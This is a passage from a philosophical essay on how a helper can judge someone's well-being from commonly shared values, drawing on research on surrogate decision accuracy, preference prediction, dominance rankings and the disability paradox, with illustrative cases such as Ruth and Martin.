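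Average stability in a general sample can also be high even if values change a lot among the few people who have just had a child, lost a partner or fallen ill. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) studied people becoming parents and found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values, which include security, conformity and tradition. This supports Tiberius's remark that having children changes what people value. But the shift was towards a common value, so a helper who assumed that a new mother cares about security would have been more accurate after the birth than before it.

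### How well people foresee their own changes

Ruth could also ask Martin whether he expects to keep valuing the same things. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, give a reason not to rely too much on his answer. In studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, they asked some participants how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected these to change over the next ten. They then compared, for example, the changes 30-year-olds predicted with the changes 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted.

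In one of the studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. They seemed willing to pay extra to indulge a taste they would probably lose.

Critics have questioned whether this shows an illusion, since people may exaggerate how much they changed in the past, perhaps because they like to think they have grown. Quoidbach and his coauthors compared their results with records of people who had taken a personality test twice, ten years apart. The comparison supported the view that people predict too little change, but it covered personality and not values.

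Soon after the paper appeared, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, a statistical one. Suppose Martin rates tradition at 4, and in ten years he is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 5. His best single prediction of his future rating is 4, so he predicts no change, but his rating will change by one point either way. A researcher who averaged the size of the changes over many people like Martin would find that they had all underestimated it. Yet none of them would have made a mistake, because they knew that they might change but not in which direction.

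Even if there is no illusion, a helper is in much the same position, because a person's best guess that he will stay as he is may still be wrong. If Martin says that he will never want to sing again, Ruth has good evidence about this winter but weaker evidence about the next ten years. The same caution applies if he says that he will always want to live near his daughter. But tastes for particular bands are less stable than the abstract values on Tiberius's list are meant to be, so the concert study probably exaggerates how much Ruth has to worry that Martin's concern for health or friendship will change.

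### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

Medical researchers have tested how well people know what someone else wants. When patients are too ill to decide, a surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, decides for them and commonly tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. To check how well surrogates do this, researchers describe an imaginary illness, ask a patient who is still able to answer whether he or she would want a certain treatment, and ask the surrogate to predict the answer.

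Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies of this kind in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed those wishes.

It is surprising that discussion didn't help, since Tiberius's first advice to helpers is to learn more. The people who had talked might have differed in other ways from those who hadn't, but a randomized trial gave a similar result. In *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*, Ditto, Danks and colleagues (2001) studied 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate. Some surrogates read the patient's written instructions before making their predictions, and some also discussed them with the patient.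 Neither made the predictions significantly more accurate, although some pairs felt they understood each other better afterward.

The egocentric bias that Tiberius describes may partly explain this. Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions about Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'. A wife who would never want to be on a ventilator tends to predict that her husband wouldn't either. Talking to him may not correct this if she assumes he means what she would mean by the same words.

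Learning about someone may still be useful despite these results, because a conversation about illness in general may not cover the case the researchers ask about. Ruth can ask Martin much more specific questions, such as whether he wants a lift on Thursday, and he will tell her. She can also see what happens. But she should not assume that knowing him for a long time, or feeling that she understands him, makes her predictions accurate.

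### Assuming what most people would choose

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) compared surrogates' predictions with a simpler method, which assumes that every patient would give the most common (modal) answer and requires no knowledge of the individual. The title of their paper states the result: *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do*.

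A simple calculation makes this less mysterious. Take a treatment that 80% of patients would refuse. Anyone who predicts refusal every time will be right 80% of the time. A surrogate who knows only the general figure, and predicts refusal at random in 80% of cases, will be right

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

or 68% of the time. This happens to be the figure that Shalowitz and his coauthors found for real surrogates. Real treatments vary, and real surrogates don't guess at random, so the match proves nothing about them. But it shows that an accuracy of 68% can be compatible with knowing very little about the individual.

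Assuming that a person has the most common preference is useful only when that preference is very common, because the assumption is right only as often as people share the preference. If patients are split 55 to 45, it is right 55% of the time, and almost any information about the person would be worth having. Surveys of values matter because they measure how widely each value is shared. If 95% of people value friendship, assuming that Martin does is likely to be right much more often than surrogates are about treatments.

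It also means that a helper's impressions have to be very reliable before they should overrule a strong general assumption. Suppose that Ruth's impressions are right 68% of the time, whether or not the person values company, and that she gets the impression that Martin does not. If 95% of people value company, the probability that he does is still

(0.95 × 0.32) ÷ (0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.68) ≈ 0.90,

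or about 90%. Her impressions would have to be right more than 95% of the time before a single one of them made it more likely than not that he is an exception.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested another rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They assumed that people want a treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of keeping the ability to reason, remember and communicate. This rule predicted patients' answers about 78% of the time, as often as surrogates did for the same scenarios. It used no information about religion, family or any other particular aim, only three abilities that almost everything else a person might value depends on.

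### From treatment choices to values

These percentages measure how well people predict each other's treatment choices, not how well they know each other's values. Two patients may both care about their families, their comfort and staying alive. One accepts a ventilator because she hopes to see her granddaughter's wedding, and the other refuses it because he doesn't want his children to spend months at his bedside. Their choices depend on what they expect to happen, what form each value takes in their lives, and how they weigh one value against another, so a surrogate who knows all of a patient's values could still predict the wrong choice.

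For this reason, the surrogate studies probably underestimate how often a helper would be right about common values. They may be a better guide to how often a helper would be right in going from "he values his family" to "he would want me to write to his daughter". That inference involves the same guesses about form and weight as in the studies, where people who had known each other for decades were wrong about a third of the time.

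The studies also rely on hypothetical questions. A patient who says at 70 that she would refuse a feeding tube may accept it at 78, when it is the only way to stay alive. Researchers who count her first answer as correct are measuring how well surrogates predict what she says in advance, which may not be what would benefit her later. Evidence about benefit would have to include how her life went after the decision. A correct prediction of what Martin would say about the choir does not show whether he would be glad to have gone.

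A rule and a surrogate with the same overall accuracy also differ ethically. If 800 of 1,000 patients want to refuse a treatment and 200 want to accept it, a rule that always predicts refusal is right about all 800 and wrong about all 200. A surrogate who is right about 80% of each group is right about 640 of the first and 160 of the second, which also makes 800. But under the rule, everyone with the unusual preference gets the wrong treatment. A helper who relies only on common values likewise always misjudges the same people, those whose values are unusual.

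### Predicting preferences from data

In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) suggested combining the two approaches. Researchers would survey many people about treatments and record characteristics such as their age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. This should predict at least as well as assuming that everyone agrees with the majority, if the recorded characteristics are related to what people want.

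Demographic traits and values may not be related closely enough. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin and colleagues found that priorities differed widely within demographic groups but not between them. Their respondents were not choosing medical treatments, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, adding a patient's age and sex will change few predictions, and the model will do little better than the majority rule and take more work. Religion might be more useful, because going to services every week is itself a sign of what a person values.

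Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a more individual method in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would train a language model on things the patient had written or said, such as emails and social media posts, to estimate what that patient would choose. In principle, this could identify people whose preferences are unusual, which the majority rule cannot do. It could also work badly for people who have written little. If Martin's emails contained only train times and thanks for birthday cards, the model could still produce a fluent answer, but that answer may largely reflect what people in general say about such treatments. People also tend to express approved values when they write for others to read, just as they do when they talk to a neighbour.

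An overall accuracy figure is not enough to judge either kind of predictor. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a model that had learned only the most common answer would score 80%, which looks better than the 68% for surrogates. A fair test would compare the model, the majority rule and surrogates on the same patients and treatments. It would also separately report the model's accuracy for the 200 patients who disagreed with the majority, since they are the only ones for whom it can improve on the rule.

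## How much is left open by abstract values

Even if Ruth knew for certain which common values Martin holds, such as health, friendship and security, she still wouldn't know whether friendship to him means dinners with a crowd or phone calls with one old friend, or how much of it he would give up to be free of pain. A value's specification is the particular form it takes in a person's life, and its weight is how much it counts against the person's other values.

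### Why broader descriptions tell a helper less

Anyone who values choral singing as a way of valuing music also values music, but many people value music and never sing. A broader description of a value therefore fits at least as many people as a narrower one. It also fits more ways of living, so it rules out fewer of the things a helper might do. With invented numbers, Ruth's position might look like this:

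| What Ruth assumes Martin values | Share of people who value it | How many of her ten ideas for Thursday would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 95% | 8 |
| Music | 60% | 4 |
| Singing with other people | 10% | 2 |
| Singing with his old choir | Almost nobody | 1 |

If Ruth assumes only that Martin values enjoyment, she is very likely to be right but can discard only two of her ideas. Assuming that he values singing with other people would let her discard eight, but without evidence she would be wrong nine times out of ten. The folder of sheet music is useful because it makes a narrower assumption much less risky.

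Health, described abstractly, leaves less open than most values do, because human bodies are much alike. Sen (1985) observes in *The Standard of Living* that being well nourished may take similar amounts of food and health care in rich and poor communities, but that entertaining friends or appearing in public without shame takes more expensive goods where most people are richer. Adam Smith had already described how the clothes and shoes a person needs to avoid shame depend on local custom. So a helper who knows the customs can often tell what hospitality or self-respect requires without knowing much about the individual. It is harder to tell what creativity requires, because neither biology nor custom settles what form it should take.

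Even the amount of food people need to be well nourished varies. Sen imagines two poor people, one of whom eats more but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. To find out whether her casseroles are doing Martin any good, Ruth should therefore check his health rather than whether he finished the dish.

### What a friend could recommend to Jane

Jane, the untalented novelist in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, values both creativity and accomplishment. A friend who knew only that she values creativity could advise her against a life without creative work, but painting, garden design and another novel would all fit that value. He might not notice that anything was wrong, since Jane does something creative every day.

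Once Jane's friend knows that she values accomplishment as well as creativity, he can see the problem. Accomplishment alone might point to bookkeeping, if she is good at it, but the two values together point to something creative that she could do well. Tiberius suggests that Jane could take up another art for which she has more talent, or learn to see the creative side of something she is already good at. To recommend either, the friend needs to know Jane's talents, which he can't learn from a list of her values.

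Tiberius uses "core values" to mean those that are more important or central to a person, or more likely to matter for their own sake. She notes that these values are often very general, and that people have to specify them to pursue them. For example, nobody can simply be creative, because a creative person has to make something in particular.

But a friend who knew only the most specific description of Jane's values could also go wrong. If all he knew was that she wanted to write novels, he might pay for a writing course and prolong her frustration. Thinking of novel-writing as a form of creativity would help him look for alternatives.

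Jane's friend can take this too far, because Jane may care about novels in particular, and then pottery would be a consolation at best. Tiberius says being a core value is a matter of degree, so Jane may value her writing partly as a way of being creative and partly for itself. Her friend could ask what she would miss if she stopped. If she talks about inventing people and giving them things to say, writing for an amateur theatre might suit her, provided she has more talent for it, but if she talks about novels, probably nothing else will do.

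### Dividing Bob's week

Bob is short of time for both his work and his family. His friends may know exactly what form each value takes in his life and still not know how he should divide his week.

Suppose he has 100 waking hours, and the fulfillment he gets from each value is the square root of the hours he gives it. The square root is a simple way to make each extra hour add less than the one before. The table shows his total fulfillment if the two values count equally and if work counts double.

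| Hours for work | Hours for family | Total, equal weights | Total, work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 36 | 64 | 14.0 | 20.0 |

Working every hour gives Bob the most success at work but not the best life. His last hours at work add very little, while his first hours with his family add a lot. Even if work counts double, he does best by keeping 20 hours for his family.

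This result depends on the diminishing returns that Tiberius expects for a normal person like Bob. If every hour were worth as much as the one before, Bob should put all his time into whichever value counted more. An unusually single-minded scientist might come closer to that.

The table also shows how several best lives can be open to one person. With equal weights, working 36 hours or 64 would give Bob very different weeks but the same total, only about 1% below the maximum. On Tiberius's theory, a difference that small does not make one life better than another. This raises a question that Matthews quotes from Tiberius's 2018 book: if several lives are equally good, "how can we identify a path forward?" Bob's friends only need to notice if he is heading for a much worse life, such as working all the time. They don't have to choose among the equally good ones for him.

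Mistakes about weights can also do little harm. If work matters twice as much as family for Bob and a friend wrongly advises an equal split between them, Bob loses only about 5% of the fulfillment he could have had. The mistake does more harm when he can't have some of each. If he had to choose between a job abroad without his family and a life at home without work, a friend who weighted the two equally would judge the options equally good, but the job would be twice as good for Bob.

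### Three options for Martin

Suppose Ruth is comparing three ways Martin could spend the next year. In option A he stays in his flat and has physiotherapy, and in option B he stays there without it. In option C he moves in with two old friends from the choir, whose house is full of stairs and far from the clinic. She scores each option out of ten on three common values.

| Option | Health | Friendship | Security |
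|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Let *h*, *f* and *s* be the weights of health, friendship and security for Martin, and suppose that the value of an option is the weighted sum of its scores. The difference between A and B is then

(8 − 6)*h* + (5 − 4)*f* + (6 − 5)*s* = 2*h* + *f* + *s*.

This is greater than zero whatever the weights are, as long as they are positive. So Ruth can tell that A is better than B without knowing how much Martin cares about each value. The difference between A and C is

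(8 − 4)*h* + (5 − 9)*f* + (6 − 6)*s* = 4(*h* − *f*),

so A is better than C only if health weighs more than friendship for Martin. Security makes no difference, because the two options score the same on it. Ruth now knows what to ask him about.

Sen's general rule is that if one life has more of some valued thing than another and no less of any, it has a higher standard of living. He calls the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering". It is partial because it leaves some pairs, such as A and C, unranked. Pattanaik and Xu (2012), in *On Dominance and Context-Dependence in Decisions Involving Multiple Attributes*, describe how decision makers often apply such a rule wherever they can and consider relative importance only where the rule gives no answer. Using common values, Ruth can apply the rule for a man she hardly knows and rule out B, but she can't choose between A and C.

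### What the comparison assumes

To say that health weighs more than friendship, Ruth has to assume that a point of one is comparable with a point of the other. If she had scored friendship out of 100, A would get 50 and C would get 90. Health would then have to weigh more than ten times as much as friendship for A to win, even though nothing about Martin had changed. She could make the scores more meaningful by asking him about particular exchanges, such as whether he would put up with two more painful days a week to see his friends every evening.

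Comparing A and B doesn't require comparable scores, because Ruth only has to rank the two options correctly on each value. Even that ranking can depend on how a value is specified. Ruth may score A higher on friendship because Martin would meet people at the clinic. But if he counts as friends only people he can talk to about his wife, and physiotherapy would make him miss his weekly call with one of them, B is better on friendship and A is no longer better on every value.

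Adding weighted scores also assumes that how much Martin benefits from one value doesn't depend on how well he is doing on another. With equal weights, A and C both total 19. But if pain keeps him from enjoying his friends, it may be more accurate to multiply the scores, which gives 240 for A and 216 for C. A now wins because its scores are more balanced. A still beats B, as it would under any method that always counts an improvement in one value as an improvement overall.

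Sen points out that dominance is hard to apply to things that are sometimes good and sometimes bad. More company might be good for Martin but a burden to the solitary Agnes. Sen thinks most of these things matter only as means, so considering what they are for often avoids the problem. Ruth could score "relationships he is glad to have" instead of "company". Martin is unlikely to have too many of those, but she would learn less from the new description about whether to knock on his door.

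### Narrowing the range of weights

Ruth can make progress without learning the exact weights. *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* (Bellanca and Biggeri, 2013) quotes an example from Sen in which one thing might count for a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as another. At all four weights, one unit of the first and two of the second are better than two of the first and one of the second. Each combination has more of one thing and less of the other, but they can be ranked without settling which weight is right.

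Ruth might be confident that health counts for at least half as much as friendship for Martin, and at most twice as much. She can then rank C above B, because B is better only if 2*h* is greater than 5*f* + *s*, and 2*h* can be at most 4*f*. She still can't rank A against C, because the range includes weights that favour each. According to Bellanca and Biggeri, Sen shows that the ranking usually becomes complete well before the weights are narrowed to a single set.

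### People who don't know their own weights

Asking Martin may not settle the matter. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with imaginary ones in which they had less money but perfect health and social relations. The imaginary income started at half the person's own and rose or fell according to their answers, for up to ten rounds. In each round people could answer "Don't know", and 26% did so at least once.

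People took longer over the rounds in which they answered "Don't know", which suggests that they found the comparison hard and weren't just being careless. But people who found the questions unclear were also more likely to give that answer, so some may have been unsure about the task rather than their values. People in poorer health also had more trouble, probably because perfect health was further from their experience. Martin may find it easier to answer a concrete question, such as whether he wants a lift on Thursday.

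Ruth can check whether Martin thinks A and C are exactly equal or simply can't compare them. Bellanca and Biggeri describe someone who can't choose between a flat in New York and one in Boston, and still can't choose when the Boston flat is replaced by a better one. If the original flats had been exactly equal, this person would have chosen the better Boston flat. So Ruth could ask Martin to imagine option A with a sunnier room. If he still can't decide, he may have no precise weights for her to discover.

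More information will sometimes help. In Sen's example, a person choosing between medical treatment and a trip abroad may find the choice easy once she knows how ill she is. Bellanca and Biggeri argue that Sen neglects real dilemmas, in which people can't rank the options and must give up one to get the other. They imagine a mother who can afford music lessons for only one of her equally talented twins. She wants to choose for a reason, and would find tossing a coin unfair and senseless. In their view, people who face such choices partly decide who they are by choosing. If Martin's choice is like this, Ruth can tell him about the stairs and the physiotherapy, but she can't work out the answer for him.

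### How far severe deprivation settles the matter

For most of the people in greatest need, the choice is as clear as the one between A and B. Bellanca and Biggeri quote Sen as saying that no one needs a complete ranking to recognize widespread hunger and premature death as unjust. Treatment and a room of his own would probably improve a sick homeless man's health and security, and make it easier for him to keep his friends.

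When relief does cost people something they value, it may still be better for them on almost any plausible weighting of their values. Suppose that moving a woman from a flooded village to a distant town would raise her health from 2 to 6 and her security from 1 to 7, but lower her friendship from 7 to 3. The move would be worse for her only if the weight on friendship were greater than the weight on health plus one and a half times the weight on security.

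Choosing between two ways of helping is harder. Imagine someone who scores 2 on all three values. Medicine would raise their health to 6, and a secure home would raise their security to 6. Either is clearly better than doing nothing, but neither dominates the other. A charity that can afford only one needs to know how much weight the person gives to health and to security, or could let the person choose.

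It can also be unclear whom to help first. Burone and Decancq measured each respondent's well-being by the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would be as good for them as their present life. For people who answered "Don't know", this was a range. When they picked out the worst-off tenth by the bottom of the range and then by the top, fewer than half of the people were in both groups. The group chosen by the bottom of the range had an average income of about €1,600 a month, and 65% of its members had answered "Don't know". The other group's average income was about €1,100. Some of the ranges were wide partly because answering "Don't know" ended the questions, but an official would still have to decide which group to help.

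Dominance itself can lead to a contradiction when a helper uses it to compare people with different weights. Suppose friendship counts three times as much as health for Martin, and health counts three times as much as friendship for his neighbour Rosa. Writing health first and friendship second:

- Martin with (9, 5) is better off than Rosa with (8, 4), because he scores higher on both values.
- Rosa is better off with (8, 4) than with (5, 9), since her weighted totals are 28 and 24.
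- Rosa with (5, 9) is better off than Martin with (4, 8), because she scores higher on both values.
- Martin is better off with (4, 8) than with (9, 5), since his weighted totals are also 28 and 24.

Martin with (9, 5) is then better off than Martin with (9, 5), which is impossible. So a helper can't always respect each person's own weights and also treat whoever has more of everything as better off.

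The contradiction does not arise when differences are very large. Suppose a helper scores people out of ten on each value, and counts one person as better off than another only if the first is at least five points ahead on every value. The better-off person then scores at least five on everything and the worse-off person at most five, so no one's own weights could reverse the order. A charity could use this rule to decide to help a starving family before a comfortable one, but not to choose between two starving families.

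## People for whom the common values mislead

Each comparison of Martin's options assumed that he cares about health, friendship and security, and left open only what form each takes for him and how much it matters to him. But some people don't care about one of these at all. Others care about it but disagree with outsiders about what it includes, and still others care about it largely because the people around them punish anyone who doesn't.

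### The grass counter, the recluse and the ascetic

A neighbour who relied on the common values might invite Rawls's grass-counting mathematician to dinner, but the mathematician would decline because he would lose an evening of counting.

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defends an objective list of five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He argues that fulfilling a desire to count grass does a person no good in itself, although any pleasure they get from it does. Knowing the total adds little, because Hooker ranks broad, explanatory knowledge above isolated facts such as old batting averages. But he could call the grass-counting mathematician's life poor and still see some value in it, because the mathematician does well on autonomy. Hooker takes autonomy to mean having important options and choosing among them by values one has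 thought about at least once.

The value fulfillment theory does not judge the mathematician's life against a list of goods. A friend using the theory would look for problems in how he is fulfilling his own values. He might be damaging his knees, which would shorten the time he can keep counting, or he might still miss mathematics. If counting makes him miserable, it does not suit him emotionally, and Tiberius can say that his life is going badly, but she allows that it may be going well if he is content and cares about nothing else.

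Neera Badhwar thinks every subjective theory has this problem. Tiberius, in an earlier version of her view developed with Alicia Hall, called values appropriate if they fit a person's emotional nature and would survive new information. Badhwar replies in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being* that such values can still be worthless, or worse. A man's values might meet both conditions even if he devotes himself to discriminating against some group, and other people would then have reason to hope he fails.

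Agnes, who wants no friends, is a more realistic case. Hooker tests whether something belongs on the list by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. For Agnes, this means adding a friend and keeping everything else the same, including her enjoyment of an empty house. That is hard to imagine, and she might well lose more pleasure from having a visitor than the friendship was worth.

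Objective theories also differ in what they imply a helper should do for Agnes. Badhwar holds that friendship, achievement and similar goods are valuable in a human life whether or not a particular person likes them, but that they become part of someone's well-being only if that person enjoys them or finds them fulfilling. She also holds that bad values prevent well-being even when the person enjoys them. On this view, Ruth would do Agnes no good by pressing company on her. Badhwar's theory of well-being requires only that people think for themselves, face reality and find happiness in worthwhile pursuits that suit them, which Agnes might manage alone.

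In a talk at the Australian National University, *Happy immoralists and satisfied loners*, Tiberius suggested that philosophers disagree about people like Agnes because there are two perspectives on well-being, which serve different practical interests. For example, a parent deciding what to encourage in a small child has good reason to treat friendlessness as a misfortune, but a neighbour deciding whether to knock on Agnes's door has much less reason to do so.

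Ascetics give up comfort and pleasure, which are both on Tiberius's list of common values. Some are at peace with this, while others want a warm bed every night and resist the desire through willpower. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, on one reading of Tiberius, the struggling ascetic's life goes well as long as her feelings don't stop her from living by her values. The reviewer adds that some readers will find this jarring. But if her feelings matter for their own sake, well-being can't consist only in fulfilling values.

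Raibley revises the values-based theory partly to deal with such cases. He argues that conscious values are only one part of human agency, which also includes fixed drives, built-in emotional responses and mental processes that people don't control, and that a person is better off when these agree with her values. The struggling ascetic would then be worse off than the peaceful one, even if they keep the same rule. Hooker would count the missed pleasure as a loss to both, although the loss might be worth it if their discipline amounts to a significant achievement.

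A helper guided by the common values would offer either woman a softer mattress, and both would refuse it. It is still worth offering them what they need to live by their rule, such as enough food to stay alive. The same goes for eyesight, which the grass counter needs in order to count.

### Whether rarity suggests a mistake

A rare value is not in itself a sign of error, because almost every specific value is rare. Hardly anyone, for example, values singing with Martin's old choir. The grass counter and Agnes are also unusual because they lack something that nearly everyone else cares about.

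Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendship would suit 960 of every 1,000 people, and that one in fifty of those 960 has stopped valuing it because of depression or some old hurt. About 19 people then reject friendship by mistake, while the 40 it doesn't suit reject it correctly, so roughly a third of those who reject it are wrong. If friendship would suit 990 people instead, about 20 would reject it by mistake and only 10 correctly, so about two-thirds would be wrong.

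The rarer true exceptions are, the more likely it is that someone who looks like one is mistaken about what is good for them. This gives helpers a reason to look again. But nobody knows how rare true exceptions are, and a helper who assumes there are almost none will treat nearly every apparent exception as a mistake. A better approach is to look for the causes of mistakes, which usually show in other ways too. Agnes has lived the same way for forty years and still enjoys her garden and her books. If Martin stopped caring about company last winter, along with music and food, he is much more likely than Agnes to be depressed.

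### The disability paradox

Outsiders also tend to misjudge how good life is for people with serious disabilities. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would think their daily lives undesirable. Whether they rated their lives well or badly, people gave similar accounts of what mattered, namely a balance between body, mind and spirit, and harmonious relationships with others. If they were right, a helper should ask about a disabled person's relationships as well as their symptoms.

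The study shows that many people with serious disabilities think they live well, but nearly half of the group did not give a good rating. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill 1999), a compilation by the campaign group Not Dead Yet in consultation with Gill, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. But "average" is a lower standard than "good", and a campaign group will naturally choose findings that help its case.

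According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), Avram Hiller's broader review of the research (2023) found strong evidence that most people with disabilities lead good lives, and that people without disabilities greatly underestimate how good. But most studies find that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and people with certain conditions rate theirs much lower. Hiller argues that discrimination doesn't explain the whole difference.

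Outsiders may expect life with a disability to be worse because they overlook what happens after the first months. People who become disabled learn new skills, take up different goals, compare themselves with different people and get used to some of the unpleasant parts. A sighted person who imagines going blind is likely to think of losing everything he now does by sight, not of what he would be doing five years later. Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, compares this to the mistake of people who expect a lottery win to make them far happier for life. The egocentric bias that Tiberius describes would make the error worse, because the sighted person imagines himself blind but with his present hobbies.

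Some philosophers and psychologists distrust disabled people's reports of their own well-being. They suspect that disabled people have lowered their standards, or that they overstate their well-being because they expect others to discount what they say or want to ward off pity. Whether lowered standards matter depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say that someone who has got used to a discomfort is better off than before. A desire theorist can say the same of someone who has given up goals he could no longer reach. An objective list theorist may think that neither change makes up for what the person lost.

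Tiberius's theory is close to the desire theory here, but on hers it also matters whether the new goals suit the person and fit with everything else he cares about. If Martin could no longer sing and came to love accompanying other singers on the piano, his success at the piano would count fully as good for him. If he only told himself that he had never cared for singing and still left the room whenever the choir was on the radio, Ruth would have reason to doubt him.

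### Whether disability is a harm

Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability does not by itself make a person's life worse, although prejudice and physical barriers often do. The Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025) contrasts this with the view of philosophers such as Peter Singer that disabled people's lives are typically worse. Barnes (2009) asks whether disability is a "difference-maker" or a "negative difference-maker". She later called it a "mere difference". In *New Podcast Release*, an interview for Singer's podcast, she says she partly regrets that phrase because a substantial disability is one of the most significant things in a person's life. She meant to contrast disability with things such as loneliness and despair, which lower well-being across a wide range of circumstances.

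Barnes thinks disability can be good, bad or neutral for a person, depending on what else is true of their life. One man who goes blind may lose his career as a surgeon, while another may find a community and a vocation he would never otherwise have known.

Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo argue that most of the conditions people call disabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves, though they allow exceptions, such as conditions that essentially involve pain. They also describe disabilities as "high-impact traits". Like religion or sex, a disability affects what a person does, whom they meet and how others treat them, so it can have large effects on well-being, for better or worse. They doubt that anyone can say with much confidence how a disabled person would fare in a world without discrimination, because such a world could take many forms and would be very unlike this one.

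The usual objection is that a disability takes away options, such as enjoying a symphony or a sunset. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman reply that people can get the same basic goods in many ways and that most people have more opportunities than they use. Someone who can't see sunsets may still find all the beauty they want in music. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may have less in reserve, so if they later lose their hearing, they lose much more than a sighted person would.

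In a related argument, Jeff McMahan says that if each disability were neutral, a person who had all of them should be no worse off than anyone else. He finds this incredible and concludes that each disability must be at least somewhat bad. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because several disabilities together could block every way of attaining some important good even if each one alone left plenty of ways open, just as a traveller may easily reach a town when one of its two roads is closed but not when both are.

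Another objection is that most people think it wrong to cause a disability but not to cure one, which would be puzzling if disability were neutral. Barnes answers that disabling someone without their consent interferes with their life, risks giving them something they won't like, and forces them through a hard period of adjustment. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that causing disability still seems wrong when none of these reasons applies. Barnes suspects it seems wrong only to people who already believe disability is bad.

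Disabled people's accounts of their own lives do not settle the matter either. Marsh separates three claims a disabled person might make: that they value being disabled, that their disability has not made them worse off, and that disabled people in general are no worse off than others. He thinks people know a good deal about what they value, so a helper should normally accept the first claim. The other two claims are comparisons that go beyond anyone's own experience. Anita, a deaf woman in one of his examples, has never lived as a hearing person. Similarly, Marsh has never been a lawyer in Australia, so he can't be sure he would have been less happy there.

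Disabled people also disagree with each other. Marsh quotes the philosopher Eric Steinhart, who has depression and osteoarthritis and says his disabilities would not be good even without stigma. Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily, is grateful for some of what she has learned from her condition but does not think the condition itself is good.

A helper needs to know both how likely a disability is to make someone worse off and how much worse, because the average harm shows neither. The encyclopedia describes two operations that each save a patient's life but leave a disability. One always restricts movement moderately. The other does no harm, or even a little good, in 98% of cases but causes total paralysis and severe pain in the other 2%. The average harm might be the same, but patients could reasonably differ about which they would prefer. So knowing only that a new neighbour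 uses a wheelchair tells Ruth very little about how well he is doing.

### What people mean by health

Nearly everyone would say that they value health, the first example on Tiberius's list of common values, but they may not agree about what it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Disability* (2016) notes that philosophical accounts of health have mentioned disability mainly to treat it as a form of disease. If deafness is a disease, Anita doesn't value every part of her health. Some disability scholars object that such classifications are presented as neutral but hide questionable values.

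Suppose Anita, who is deaf, has an ear infection. Almost anyone would want the pain to stop, so a doctor can treat the infection without asking what she thinks of being deaf. But the doctor would need to ask before recommending an operation to give her hearing. Anita may value health, as everyone does, without considering deafness a health problem.

Martha Nussbaum made a similar correction to her list of the capabilities a good human life requires. An early version included being able to use the five senses, which implied that deaf and blind people could not flourish. She later changed this to being able to use "the senses", in any combination. The new wording includes more people but, like any more abstract description, gives a helper less guidance. Jerome Segal had already raised a broader objection in 1998, that most people would accept that a life can go very well without one or another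 of the capabilities she considered essential.

Nearly everyone probably values health in a narrower sense: freedom from pain, enough energy to get through the day and not dying early. Fewer people value normal functioning, so helpers can rely on the narrower sense but should ask before they assume anything more.

### Values that a society enforces

Anita's case shows the risk of trusting outsiders' judgments too much. Trusting a person's own values too much can also be a mistake, if other people have forced those values on her.

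Suppose Ruth works with Nina, who is twenty-four and lives with her parents. Nina gives her wages to her father, who hits her when she comes home late. Everyone she knows thinks a good daughter stays at home and obeys, and she says family matters to her more than anything. Close family ties are on the list of common values, and Nina's attachment to hers is socially approved, stable and typical. The method seems to imply that Ruth should help Nina be a better daughter, perhaps by covering the end of her shift so that she is never late.

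In this case, the approval and stability are poor evidence that the value suits Nina. A woman who left home would lose her relatives, her lodging and her reputation, so few leave, and those who stay have good reason to value staying. These penalties would keep the value in place whether or not it was good for the women. Ruth would learn more from women who grew up with the same norm but no longer face the penalties, such as Nina's cousins in another city. If they telephone home every Sunday but would never hand over their wages, they are probably better suited to affection for their families than to obedience.

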